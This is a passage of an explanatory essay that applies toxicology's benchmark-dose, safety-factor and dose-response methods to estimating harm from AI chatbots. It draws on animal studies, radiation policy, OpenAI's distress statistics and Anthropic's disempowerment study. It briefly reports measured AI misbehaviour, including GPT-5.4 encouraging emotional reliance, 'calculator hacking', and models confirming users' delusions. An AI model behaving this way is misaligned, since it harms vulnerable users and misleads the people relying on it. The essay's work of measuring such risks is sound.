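| Dose (mg/kg) | Animals | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |

An assessor fits the one-hit curve with an added term for illness at zero dose:

R(d) = 1 − exp(−a − bd)

The best fit is a = 0.105 and b = 0.0182, which reproduces all three shares. The extra risk is then 1 − exp(−bd), because the background term cancels. Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes (2014), in *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis*, give the solution for this curve:

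BMD = −ln(1 − benchmark response) / b

The benchmark dose for a 10% response is 0.1054/0.0182, or 5.8 mg/kg. The true slope might be steeper than the best-fit slope of 0.0182. The steepest slope consistent with the data, at a one-sided 95% limit, is about 0.0288, which gives a lower limit on the benchmark dose (BMDL) of 3.7 mg/kg.

The NOAEL in this study is 10 mg/kg, because the difference between 10 and 4 sick animals is not significant (p = 0.07). Yet the estimated extra risk at that dose is 17%. Suppose the researchers use 160 animals in each group and find the same percentages.

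| Animals per group | NOAEL | BMD | BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 mg/kg | 5.8 mg/kg | 3.7 mg/kg |
| 160 | None found | 5.8 mg/kg | 4.5 mg/kg |

In the larger study, even the lower dose causes statistically significant harm, so there is no NOAEL and regulators would normally set a stricter limit. But the BMDL rises because the larger study narrows the range of plausible slopes, so a limit based on the BMDL doesn't penalize a company for paying to test more animals.

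### Averaging several curves

The one-hit curve fits the invented data perfectly, but usually more than one curve fits real data well. *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues, 2014) fits eight common curves to a study of cumene, an industrial solvent. Mice breathed air with 0, 125, 250 or 500 parts per million of cumene for two years. Of the 50 mice in each group, 4, 31, 42 and 46 developed lung tumours. Since 62% of the mice had tumours at 125 parts per million, the benchmark dose lies well below that concentration, where the curves differ most.

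The researchers gave each curve a weight:

weight = probability of the data under this curve / sum of that probability over all eight curves

This formula treats the curves as equally likely at the start. Each probability is an average over the possible values of the curve's parameters, so a curve does not gain weight just because one setting fits well.

| Curve | Weight | BMD (parts per million) | BMDL (parts per million) |
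|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 37% | 31.2 | 15.9 |
| Log-probit | 35% | 30.1 | 15.3 |
| One-hit with background | 23% | 18.1 | 14.8 |
| Weibull | 4% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Two-stage | 1% | 21.2 | 16.3 |
| Logistic, probit and quadratic | Under 0.1% | 43.3 to 76.4 | 35.6 to 66.2 |
| Weighted average | | 27.4 | 15.2 |

An assessor who had used only the quadratic curve would have started from a dose more than four times the averaged estimate. Averaging gives that curve almost no influence because it fits badly. To get the BMDL in the last row, the researchers combined the eight weighted distributions of plausible benchmark doses and took the value with 5% of the combined distribution below it, rather than averaging the other BMDLs.

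More data would not correct for a wrong curve. In simulations where the true benchmark dose was known, Fang and colleagues found that a single curve of the wrong type often gave a lower limit that was too high, even with 1,000 animals at each dose. Averaging several curves gave a limit close to the one from the correct curve, but averaging only helps if at least one of the candidate curves fits well.

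### The Bayesian method and its critics

EFSA had recommended averaging since 2017, and in 2022 it also adopted Bayesian statistics. An assessor now starts with a prior distribution, which describes what was known before the study about the benchmark dose and the background rate of illness. The assessor then uses the study's data to update the prior to a posterior distribution. The data largely determine the result if the prior is vague, but the assessor can also include earlier measurements of how often undosed mice develop tumours.

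The lower limit is also easier to interpret under the Bayesian method. Under the older method, 95% confidence meant that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the calculated limits would lie below the true benchmark dose. Under the Bayesian method, there is a 5% probability that the benchmark dose is below the limit, given the data, the prior and the curves. More and colleagues also prefer the new method because it needs less computing time than the older way of averaging, which relied on thousands of simulated repeats. They warn assessors to choose the prior before seeing the results, because assessors who wait could choose one that gives the answer they want.

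For the cumene data, the choice of curve affected the lower limit more than the change of statistical method did. With the one-hit curve, the Bayesian method gave a lower limit of 14.8 parts per million and the older method gave 13.6. Across all eight curves, the Bayesian lower limits ranged from 14.8 to 66.2 parts per million.

COT accepts that the benchmark dose has scientific advantages but recommends using it alongside the NOAEL, not in its place. Most of its objections concern curve fitting in general rather than Bayesian statistics:

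- Many older studies used a few widely spaced doses, which reveal little about the shape of the curve. If harm appears only at the highest dose, a NOAEL may be the only option.
- Assessors may choose the datasets that are easiest to fit and ignore more informative ones.
- Different programs can give different answers from the same data, and some users treat the software as a black box.
- When UK advisers discussed the draft of EFSA's guidance in 2022, they noted that it paid more attention to statistics than to biology.

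Regulators also disagree on whether to select one curve or average several. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), as COT summarizes it, recommends selecting one well-fitting curve because an average is harder to interpret. EPA's software now offers Bayesian averaging, but the agency has not issued guidance on using it.

Crump's criticism of the NOAEL holds despite COT's objections, because an assessor who avoids fitting a curve still doesn't know how much harm the study missed. But the objections show that a benchmark dose depends on choices that outsiders need to see. Outsiders would equally need to see how a developer chose which test results to fit.

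### A benchmark dose for a language model

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark dose for a language model's harmful outputs. The calculation here therefore applies the toxicologists' formulas to the illustrative service, with a billion messages a day and a harmful-output rate of one in a million.

Let the dose be n, the number of messages sent to the service, and let the response be at least one harmful output. With no messages there are no outputs, so R(0) = 0 and the extra risk is simply R(n). If the messages are independent draws from the service's traffic, the single-hit formula gives

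R(n) ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

where p is the harmful-output rate. This is the curve from the invented animal study without the background term, so the benchmark dose for a 10% response is

BMD = −ln(0.9)/p = 0.1054/p

At a rate of one harmful output per million messages, the benchmark dose is about 105,000 messages. The service handles 11,574 messages a second, so it reaches that dose in about nine seconds.

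The developer does not know p, so it needs a lower limit on the benchmark dose. That comes from an upper limit on p. If a test of m messages produces no harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/m, and therefore

BMDL ≈ 0.1054 × m/3 ≈ 0.035 × m

A test of 100,000 messages with no harmful outputs supports a lower limit on the benchmark dose of only about 3,500 messages, roughly 1/28 of the number tested.

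| Clean test messages | BMDL | Time for the service to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.003 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3,500 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3,000,000 | 105,000 | 9 seconds |
| 1,000,000,000 | 35,000,000 | 51 minutes |

Using the BMDL corrects the flaw in the pass-fail test, because a developer who tests more gets a higher BMDL. The BMDL can also be calculated from a test that finds harmful outputs. Two harmful outputs in 100,000 messages give an upper limit on the rate of 6.3 per 100,000 and a BMDL of about 1,700 messages. All these figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader detects only one in five harmful outputs, the BMDL from a test that finds none in 100,000 messages falls to about 700.

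This calculation takes the shape of the curve from the assumption of independence and uses the test only to estimate the slope, whereas the animal studies fit a curve to several doses. Averaging over curves would be possible only if the developer also tested how the probability of harm changes with something else, such as the length of a conversation.

### Choosing a better response

"At least one harmful output" is the wrong response to use for a large service, as the last row of the table shows. Even if a test on a full day's traffic found no harmful outputs, the limit would be less than an hour of traffic. A model 100 times safer would still reach its benchmark dose after 15 minutes of traffic, or 95 times a day.

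The construction also measures risk differently from toxicology. In an animal study, R(d) is the share of animals that fall ill when each receives dose d. For the service, R(n) is the chance that anyone receives a harmful output when all the users together send n messages. The equivalent in toxicology would be the amount of a chemical a whole country could consume before one person fell ill, which would be tiny for almost any substance and would depend on the size of the country. If the company split its service into 1,000 smaller ones running the same model, each would take 1,000 times as long to reach its benchmark dose, but users would receive just as many harmful outputs.

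The response does suit outputs so dangerous that a single one could be a catastrophe. To keep the chance of any such output below 10% over a year, the service would have to produce fewer than about one per 3.5 trillion messages. Ordinary sampling could not feasibly demonstrate a rate that low, so a developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the knowledge to produce the output or that a separate barrier blocks it.

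For less extreme harms, the share of users who receive a harmful output is the natural counterpart of the share of animals that fall ill, and the dose is the number of messages each user sends. The benchmark dose for a 10% response is still 105,000 messages, which is now 29 years of use at ten messages a day. A 10% response would be far too lax a standard, since it would mean harmful outputs for 10 million of the service's 100 million users. Toxicologists settled on 10% because they can rarely afford enough animals to measure a smaller response. A developer can test millions of messages and could choose 0.1%, for which the benchmark dose is 1,000 messages, or 100 days of use. The developer would need to test 3 million messages without a harmful output to support 1,000 as a lower limit on that dose.

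The developer could express the same risk as harmful outputs per user-year, meaning one person using the service for a year. If each person sends 3,650 messages a year, or 10 a day, the illustrative service has 3.65 harmful outputs per 1,000 user-years. This rate falls in proportion as the model becomes safer, as the expected number of harmful outputs does, but it does not rise when the service gains users. The rate is an average, so some people face more risk than it suggests. Someone who sends 100 messages a day has ten times the risk, and someone who often asks about self-harm may have a much higher risk per message.

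For deliberate misuse, a better dose is the number of attempts per request, and the response is the share of harmful requests that succeed. The shape of this curve is also uncertain, because requests differ in risk. In an invented example, the probability that an attempt succeeds averages one in 1,000 across requests. If every request has that probability, 10% of requests succeed within about 105 attempts. If the probabilities instead follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 200, reaching 10% takes about 140 attempts. Reaching 50% takes about 690 attempts in the first case and 6,200 in the second. Choosing a small benchmark response therefore makes the result less sensitive to the shape of the curve, provided the tester has enough data to measure that response.

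| Response | Dose | Benchmark dose | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one harmful output from the service | Messages to the service | 105,000 messages, or 9 seconds (10% response) | Outputs that could be catastrophic |
| Share of users who receive one | Messages per user | 1,000 messages, or 100 days (0.1% response) | Risk to ordinary users |
| Share of harmful requests that succeed | Attempts per request | 105 to 140 attempts in the invented case (10% response) | Limits on retries |

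All three responses count outputs. To set a benchmark dose for injuries, researchers would need to follow users, but they wouldn't need to sort them into a few dose groups. Hardy and colleagues describe a study of workers that recorded each person's estimated exposure and whether their eye-hand coordination was normal or abnormal. They fitted a curve to the individual records and found a benchmark dose of 173 and a lower limit of 92, in the study's units of exposure. Researchers could treat each person's hours with a chatbot as the dose and a diagnosis or a hospital visit as the response, although people who choose to use a chatbot for longer may differ in other ways.

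Each of EFSA's standard curves only rises or only falls as the dose increases, so they could not fit the results of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model. For an effect like that, a developer would need a curve that can rise and then fall, and there might be two benchmark doses, one on each side of the peak.

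## Safety factors and the step from test to real use

A benchmark dose causes harm by definition, often to one animal in ten, so regulators must set the limit for people far below it. They start from the BMDL, a cautious lower estimate of that dose, and either divide it by safety factors or draw a straight line from it down to zero. AI developers face a similar adjustment because the rate of harmful outputs in a test may differ from the rate in real use.

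### Two ways to set a limit

Regulators usually divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the test animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

limit = BMDL / (10 × 10)

US regulators call this limit a reference dose. They may add further factors, for example when a study was short.

The straight-line method assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. If BMDL10 is the lower limit on the dose that causes a 10% extra risk, the line from that point to zero has the slope

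slope = 0.10 / BMDL10

The risk at any low dose is the slope times the dose, so the dose for a risk of 1 in a million is 0.000001 / slope, which equals BMDL10 / 100,000.

The invented chemical in the previous section had a BMDL of 3.7 mg/kg. Safety factors would give a limit of 0.037 mg/kg, and the straight line would give 0.000037 mg/kg, a thousand times lower. (This skips the EPA's step of converting an animal dose to its human equivalent before drawing the line.) People exposed at the higher limit have a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the straight line is right, and no risk if the chemical is harmless below some dose above 0.037 mg/kg.

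The line gives a risk for every dose, so officials can compare the benefit of a stricter limit with its cost. Safety factors give one acceptable dose and no estimate of the risk above or below it. A developer who used only safety factors would still have a pass-fail test, although a better-founded one.

### When the EPA uses each method

For effects other than cancer, the EPA normally divides by safety factors. For cancer, EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) make the choice depend on how the chemical causes tumours. Assessors should use the straight line in three situations:

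- The chemical directly damages DNA and causes mutations.
- People already receive doses close to those that begin the process leading to cancer, so any addition raises the risk roughly in proportion.
- Nobody knows how the chemical causes tumours, and a straight line is scientifically plausible.

The third is a default that the EPA chose because it generally protects health. The slope is an upper-bound estimate, so the true risk may be lower.

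Assessors can use a reference dose for a carcinogen only if they have enough evidence to establish how it causes cancer and to conclude that its effect is not linear at low doses. Some chemicals need both methods, for example one that causes tumours mainly by killing cells at high doses and by causing mutations at lower doses. The guidelines don't bind the agency, and they recommend a biological model of the particular chemical over either default when the data can support one.

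### The dispute over the straight line

The linear no-threshold model is most contentious for radiation. Its defenders argue that even a small amount of radiation can damage the DNA in a cell, and that one damaged cell can grow into a tumour. Large studies of nuclear workers also suggest that low doses raise the risk of cancer (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The model has support among proponents of nuclear power too. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants the United States to lead in nuclear energy, backs keeping it.

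Opponents reply that cells repair much of their DNA damage, so a body may cope with small doses even if doses a thousand times larger would be dangerous. Some argue that low doses are beneficial. Opponents also point to the lack of direct evidence of harm at the current US limits of 100 millirem (mrem) a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), the nuclear engineer Steven Biegalski says there is really no evidence of a negative health effect at those limits. The average American receives about 620 mrem a year from natural and human-made sources.

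The lack of evidence of harm at low doses is weaker support for a safe threshold than it seems. Using the linear model, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates that 100 mrem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need to follow about 200,000 exposed and 200,000 unexposed people until death to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could hide a real effect or produce a false one. Yet if a million people received that dose every year for life, the linear model predicts 3,500 extra cancer deaths, while a model with a threshold above 100 mrem a year predicts none.

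The same limitation prevents supporters from proving that the line continues to zero. Their better argument is that a regulator has to assume some curve, and no other has comparable support. The choice matters for workers. Pappas reports an estimate by the epidemiologist David Richardson that a worker who received the full 5,000 mrem every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to their lifetime risk of cancer. The US workplace safety regulator considers one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk.

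### Where US policy stands

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and to consider fixed radiation limits instead. The order also targeted the ALARA principle, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit. In an essay in *Elicitation*, Bogen objects that the order cited no evidence for its criticism of the model, and that the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the model as recently as 2021.

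The commission, or NRC, released its proposed rule in July 2026. It kept the linear model because, as Pappas quotes it, there was no "consensus-supported, regulation ready alternative". But it proposed to drop ALARA, arguing that the principle was too subjective and led to excessive caution at very low doses. Under the proposal, an operator's duty would depend on the dose to the public:

| Dose to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
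|---|---|
| Below 25 mrem a year | Nothing further to reduce it |
| 25 to 100 mrem a year | Consider reducing it, and may weigh the cost against the benefit |
| Above 100 mrem a year | Stay below this limit unless the NRC allows a variance |

Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, thinks the change is fair because operators had stopped asking whether a reduction was reasonable and drove doses as low as possible. Others expect doses to rise. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 3 mrem a year, and the proposal would require action only at 25 mrem. The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save the industry $9.53 million a year, which is little for an industry where one plant can cost more than $30 billion.

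By the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own figures, 25 mrem a year would add about 9 cancer deaths per 10,000 people over a lifetime. The commission therefore accepts a risk when it requires no action below that dose. In the Red Book's terms, it kept its risk assessment and changed its risk management. That is a legitimate kind of decision, but the public can judge it only if the commission states the risk it is accepting.

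The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives August 31 as the deadline for public comments. A few days earlier, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the commission was still preparing the change. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

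Chemical policy has moved further from the Red Book. The EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which for nearly forty years produced the government's authoritative assessments of individual chemicals, including reference doses and cancer slopes. The memo, as Bogen describes it, changes who makes these assessments but not the formulas. A separate proposed rule, however, would weaken the methods the EPA uses under the main US law on industrial chemicals. Policy offices that choose between a straight line and a safety factor can change a limit a thousandfold, as in the invented example, without openly deciding to accept more risk.

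### Why a population may have no threshold

A population may have no safe dose even if each person can tolerate some dose without harm, as opponents of the linear model often argue. If each person falls ill only when the dose exceeds their own threshold, the share of people who fall ill at a given dose is the share whose threshold is below that dose. If thresholds vary so widely that a few people have very low ones, those people will fall ill even at very small doses.

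A population's dose-response curve can lack a threshold without being a straight line. The table uses invented individual thresholds that follow a lognormal distribution, with a median of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log10 scale. In the last column, everyone already receives 20 mg of a substance that acts in the same way, and the figures count only the additional people who fall ill.

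| Added dose | Extra share ill, no earlier exposure | Extra share ill, 20 mg earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 1 mg | 0.003% | 0.65% |
| 0.1 mg | 1 in a billion | 0.065% |

Without earlier exposure, the risk falls much faster than the dose but never reaches zero. With earlier exposure, the risk is almost proportional to the added dose, because some people are always just below their threshold and a small addition puts them over it. Disease can have the same effect as earlier exposure if it uses up part of a person's tolerance.

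In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a successor to the Red Book, the National Research Council recommended that the EPA stop treating cancer and other effects as fundamentally different, and redefine the reference dose as the dose at which a stated share of the population is at risk. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) shows how to calculate such a dose by replacing each fixed factor of 10 with a probability distribution. The result might be the dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people suffer an effect of a given size, whereas a conventional reference dose comes with no stated percentage or confidence level.

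The method also avoids compounding cautious assumptions. Suppose two independent factors each have a median of 3 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10. Multiplying the two cautious values gives 100, but if both factors follow lognormal distributions, their product has a 5% chance of exceeding 49.

### What a factor for a model should cover

A developer needs to extrapolate from test conversations to real ones, rather than from rats to people. Four differences between test and real conversations could make the real rate of harmful outputs higher than the forecast.

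Traffic changes as news events, school terms and new connected apps alter what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehavior, rates varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changing traffic may explain only part of the variation. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is right in the first week may be wrong a month later.

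Simulated tools behave differently from real ones, and a model may misbehave only after a tool fails. Developers also can't use past errors to predict what will happen when they give a model an entirely new tool. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such sudden changes.

A rate averaged over all traffic can hide a small group at much higher risk. Suppose 1% of users receive harmful outputs at a rate of 50 per 100,000 replies, the rest at 0.5, and everyone sends the same number of messages. The average is then about 1 per 100,000, and multiplying it by a safety factor of 10 still gives a rate well below that of the most exposed group. A developer who can identify such a group should measure its rate directly, just as the EPA prefers data on a particular chemical to a default.

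**Graders make mistakes.** If a grader catches only one harmful output in five, the developer needs a safety factor of 5 to correct for the misses. The developer can't estimate this factor from past forecast errors if the same grader was used for both the forecasts and the later measurements. False positives raise the measured rate, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to offset the misses.

### Using forecast errors to set the factor

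Toxicologists settled on a safety factor of 10 partly by convention. A developer can instead choose a factor based on how far earlier forecasts fell short. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehavior, and the table shows how many of the actual rates exceeded the forecast multiplied by each factor.

| Safety factor | Categories in which the actual rate was still higher |
|---|---|
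| 1 (no adjustment) | 12 of 20 |
| 1.5 | 9 of 20 |
| 2 | 5 of 20 |
| 3 | 3 of 20 |
| 4 | 1 of 20 |
| 10 | 1 of 20 |
| 25 | 0 of 20 |

The median error was a factor of about 1.5, but a safety factor of 1.5 would have left nearly half of the forecasts too low. Half of all errors were larger than the median, and nine of the ten largest were forecasts that were too low. If the larger errors had been evenly divided between forecasts that were too high and too low, a factor of 1.5 would have failed in about a quarter of the categories.

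Suppose a developer had decided to release GPT-5.4 only if it encouraged emotional reliance in fewer than 20 per 100,000 replies. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 32.1. A safety factor of 1.5 raises the forecast to 15.9, so the model would have passed despite exceeding the limit in actual use. It would have failed with a factor of 4, which raises the forecast to 42.4.

A strong correlation between forecasts and outcomes would not justify a smaller safety factor, because the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were three times too low. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons covering three models, which shows that the method distinguishes common misbehavior from rare misbehavior.

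A factor of 4 covers 19 of the 20 categories, but that does not mean it would cover 95% of future ones. If a new category is like the existing 20, there is a 1 in 21 chance that its underestimate will be worse than any of theirs. To be about 95% sure of covering it, a developer would need a factor of 21, the size of the worst underestimate. Even that factor may be too small, since all 20 forecasts concern one model and a single fault in the simulation could affect many of them.

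The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right, so multiplying it by 21 could delay a model that was safe enough. Using separate factors for different kinds of behavior would make such delays less likely. Among the 11 categories of harmful content, the worst underestimate was a factor of 3.5, so a factor of 4 would have covered them all. The factor of 21 came from calculator hacking, which depends on a browser. A developer could use a larger factor for behavior that involves tools until the simulation improves, then check both factors at the next release. Outside auditors who use WildChat, the public collection of conversations, would need larger factors, because Williams and colleagues found larger average errors with it than with OpenAI's recent traffic.

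These factors already include errors from changing traffic and imperfect tools, so a developer should not add separate factors for them. The grader's mistakes need their own factor. In the earlier example, 3 million test messages with no harmful output supported a lower limit on the benchmark dose of 1,000 messages per user, or 100 days of use, for a 0.1% chance of receiving a harmful output. Dividing by 4 for forecast error gives 250 messages. Dividing again by 5, for a grader that catches one in five harmful outputs, gives 50 messages, or five days of use.

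### Outputs rise in a straight line, but injuries may not

The straight line is a hypothesis about how cells respond to radiation, but for harmful outputs it follows from arithmetic, because the expected number of harmful outputs is the traffic times the average per-query probability. That number is above zero at any level of traffic unless the probability is zero.

Injuries depend on how people respond to what they read. Suppose, for illustration, that a user is injured only after receiving at least two harmful outputs in a year. The table applies this assumption to the illustrative service, which produces one harmful output per million messages.

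| Pattern of use | Harmful outputs a year | Injured users a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million users, 10 messages a day each | 365,000 | about 660 |
| 100 million users, 20 messages a day each | 730,000 | about 2,650 |
| 10 million users, 100 messages a day each | 365,000 | about 6,500 |

If everyone's use doubles, harmful outputs double but injuries quadruple. If the original traffic is concentrated among a tenth of the users, the number of harmful outputs stays the same but injuries rise about tenfold. A developer who knew only the total traffic and the harmful-output rate could not distinguish this concentrated use from the original pattern.

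Other assumptions give different curves. If one harmful output is enough to injure a user and later ones cause no further injury, injuries level off among heavy users. If some users are already close to a crisis, even one harmful output may injure them, though most users would need several. Injuries could then rise in proportion to use at low levels, for the same reason that earlier exposure straightened the curve for the invented chemical.

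Straight-line extrapolation is also less cautious for a chatbot than for a chemical. Toxicologists usually extrapolate down from high doses, so if the true curve bends upwards, the line overestimates the risk at low doses. With the same curve, a developer who extrapolated up from ordinary users to the heaviest ones would underestimate the risk to the heaviest users.

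## From a harmful output to harm in a population

Even an accurate forecast of harmful outputs gives a developer no estimate of how many injuries will follow. To get one, an assessor has to multiply five terms:

expected harm = users × messages per user × harmful-output rate × chance that an output changes the user × average severity of the change

The first three terms give the number of harmful outputs. The fourth is the chance that a user acts on an output or thinks differently because of it. Severity is the resulting damage, measured for example in days of illness, and it is zero if the action or change in thinking does no damage.

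The illustrative service produces 1,000 harmful outputs a day. Suppose one in 100 changes the user, and each change causes an average of five days of illness. The expected harm is then 1,000 × 0.01 × 5, or 50 days of illness for each day of operation. If the chance of a change could be anywhere from one in 10 to one in 10,000, the expected harm ranges from 500 days to half a day. Measuring the harmful-output rate more precisely would barely narrow that range.

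| Term | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Users | ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 |
| Messages per user | Developers hold the records but publish few figures |
| Harmful-output rate | Williams and colleagues give rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior |
| Chance that an output changes the user | Trials of persuasion and attachment, and signs in conversations that users acted on a reply |
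| Severity | Mostly individual cases, which give no average |

Newer figures on teenagers appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. It says OpenAI found that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. An assessor would need the whole distribution of use, because injuries may rise faster than use among the heaviest users.

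### OpenAI's count of people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of distress in a given week. The table converts these shares to numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
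| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added to get a total, because some people appear in more than one. They count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT's reply was harmful. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die is in the first row even if the answer is caring and includes a helpline number. Much of this distress has nothing to do with chatbots. The newsletter Platformer, which published the same conversion, points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year.

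Counts that describe users are easy to confuse with counts that describe the model. OpenAI found signs of users' heightened attachment in 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. The two rates measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence.

OpenAI also tested how often its replies met its own standard. An automated grader scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each test. For real traffic, OpenAI published only the relative fall in replies that did not fully meet the standard.

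| Subject | Earlier GPT-5, difficult tests | Updated GPT-5, difficult tests | Fall in substandard replies, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% met the standard | 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the 9% failure rate on suicide is not the rate in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. The data give no basis for multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week.

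The relative figures don't show how often replies still fail. A 65% fall could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply, that would leave 42,000 substandard replies a week in the first case and 420 in the second. The standard is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

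### Anthropic's "disempowerment potential"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published absolute rates for a different hazard in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their own values.

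A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to such an effect. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A patient depends on the doctor for information and prescriptions, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it occurs depends on what the doctor does. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe grade:

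| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the model | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the measured rate of severe reality distortion potential would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day. This figure is uncertain because the grader could have mistaken moderate conversations for severe ones. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a person's, but that check would miss this mistake, which is only one level off. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, so if the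 grader labeled one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe rate.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted or acting on a false belief. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, but none of value judgment distortion. Dividing these figures by the rates of moderate or severe potential gives a rough estimate of the fourth term in the chain. About one in ten conversations with reality distortion potential showed signs of a real effect, as did about one in 50 with action distortion potential.

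These fractions could be too low, since a user who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. They could also overstate Claude's effect. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users sought confirmation and built on it, so some may have already held the belief.

User ratings are a poor substitute for such measurements. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others. They gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favorably. A developer who waited for complaints would therefore miss many harmful conversations.

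### Topics and vulnerable users

The rates vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which featured in about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall even though no one would be safer.

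About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Both disempowerment potential and signs of a real effect became more common as vulnerability increased. This matters because multiplying averages along the chain gives the wrong answer when the same people have high values for several terms. Suppose 1% of users are in crisis, receive harmful outputs at ten times the rate of other users, and are ten times as likely to be injured by each one. Their risk would be 100 times that of other users, and they would suffer about half of all injuries. Multiplying the average rate of harmful outputs by the average chance of injury across users would underestimate the total by about 40%. An assessor should calculate the chain separately for each group and add the results.

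Some safeguards for vulnerable people act after the model has produced a harmful output. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that can alert parents to dangerous conversations. These alerts don't change the rate of harmful outputs, but they may reduce the chance of an injury. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that linking can take hours and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the assessment, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if the testers' accounts were typical, a dozen failures would be consistent with alerts that work about one time in five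 on new accounts.

### Background risk

Background risk is the harm that would occur without the exposure. UN News (2025) gives the global suicide rate in 2021 as 8.9 per 100,000 people. Among 800 million people with that rate, the expected number of suicides in a year is

800,000,000 × 8.9/100,000 = 71,200

or about 1,370 a week, even if no one had ever used a chatbot. This is a rough figure. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) notes that the rate is age-standardised, meaning that statisticians adjusted it to a standard mix of ages, and ChatGPT's users have a different mix. Regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give anywhere from 32,000 to 92,000 deaths.

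The harm a chatbot adds is a difference between two risks:

added harm = users × (risk with the chatbot − risk without it)

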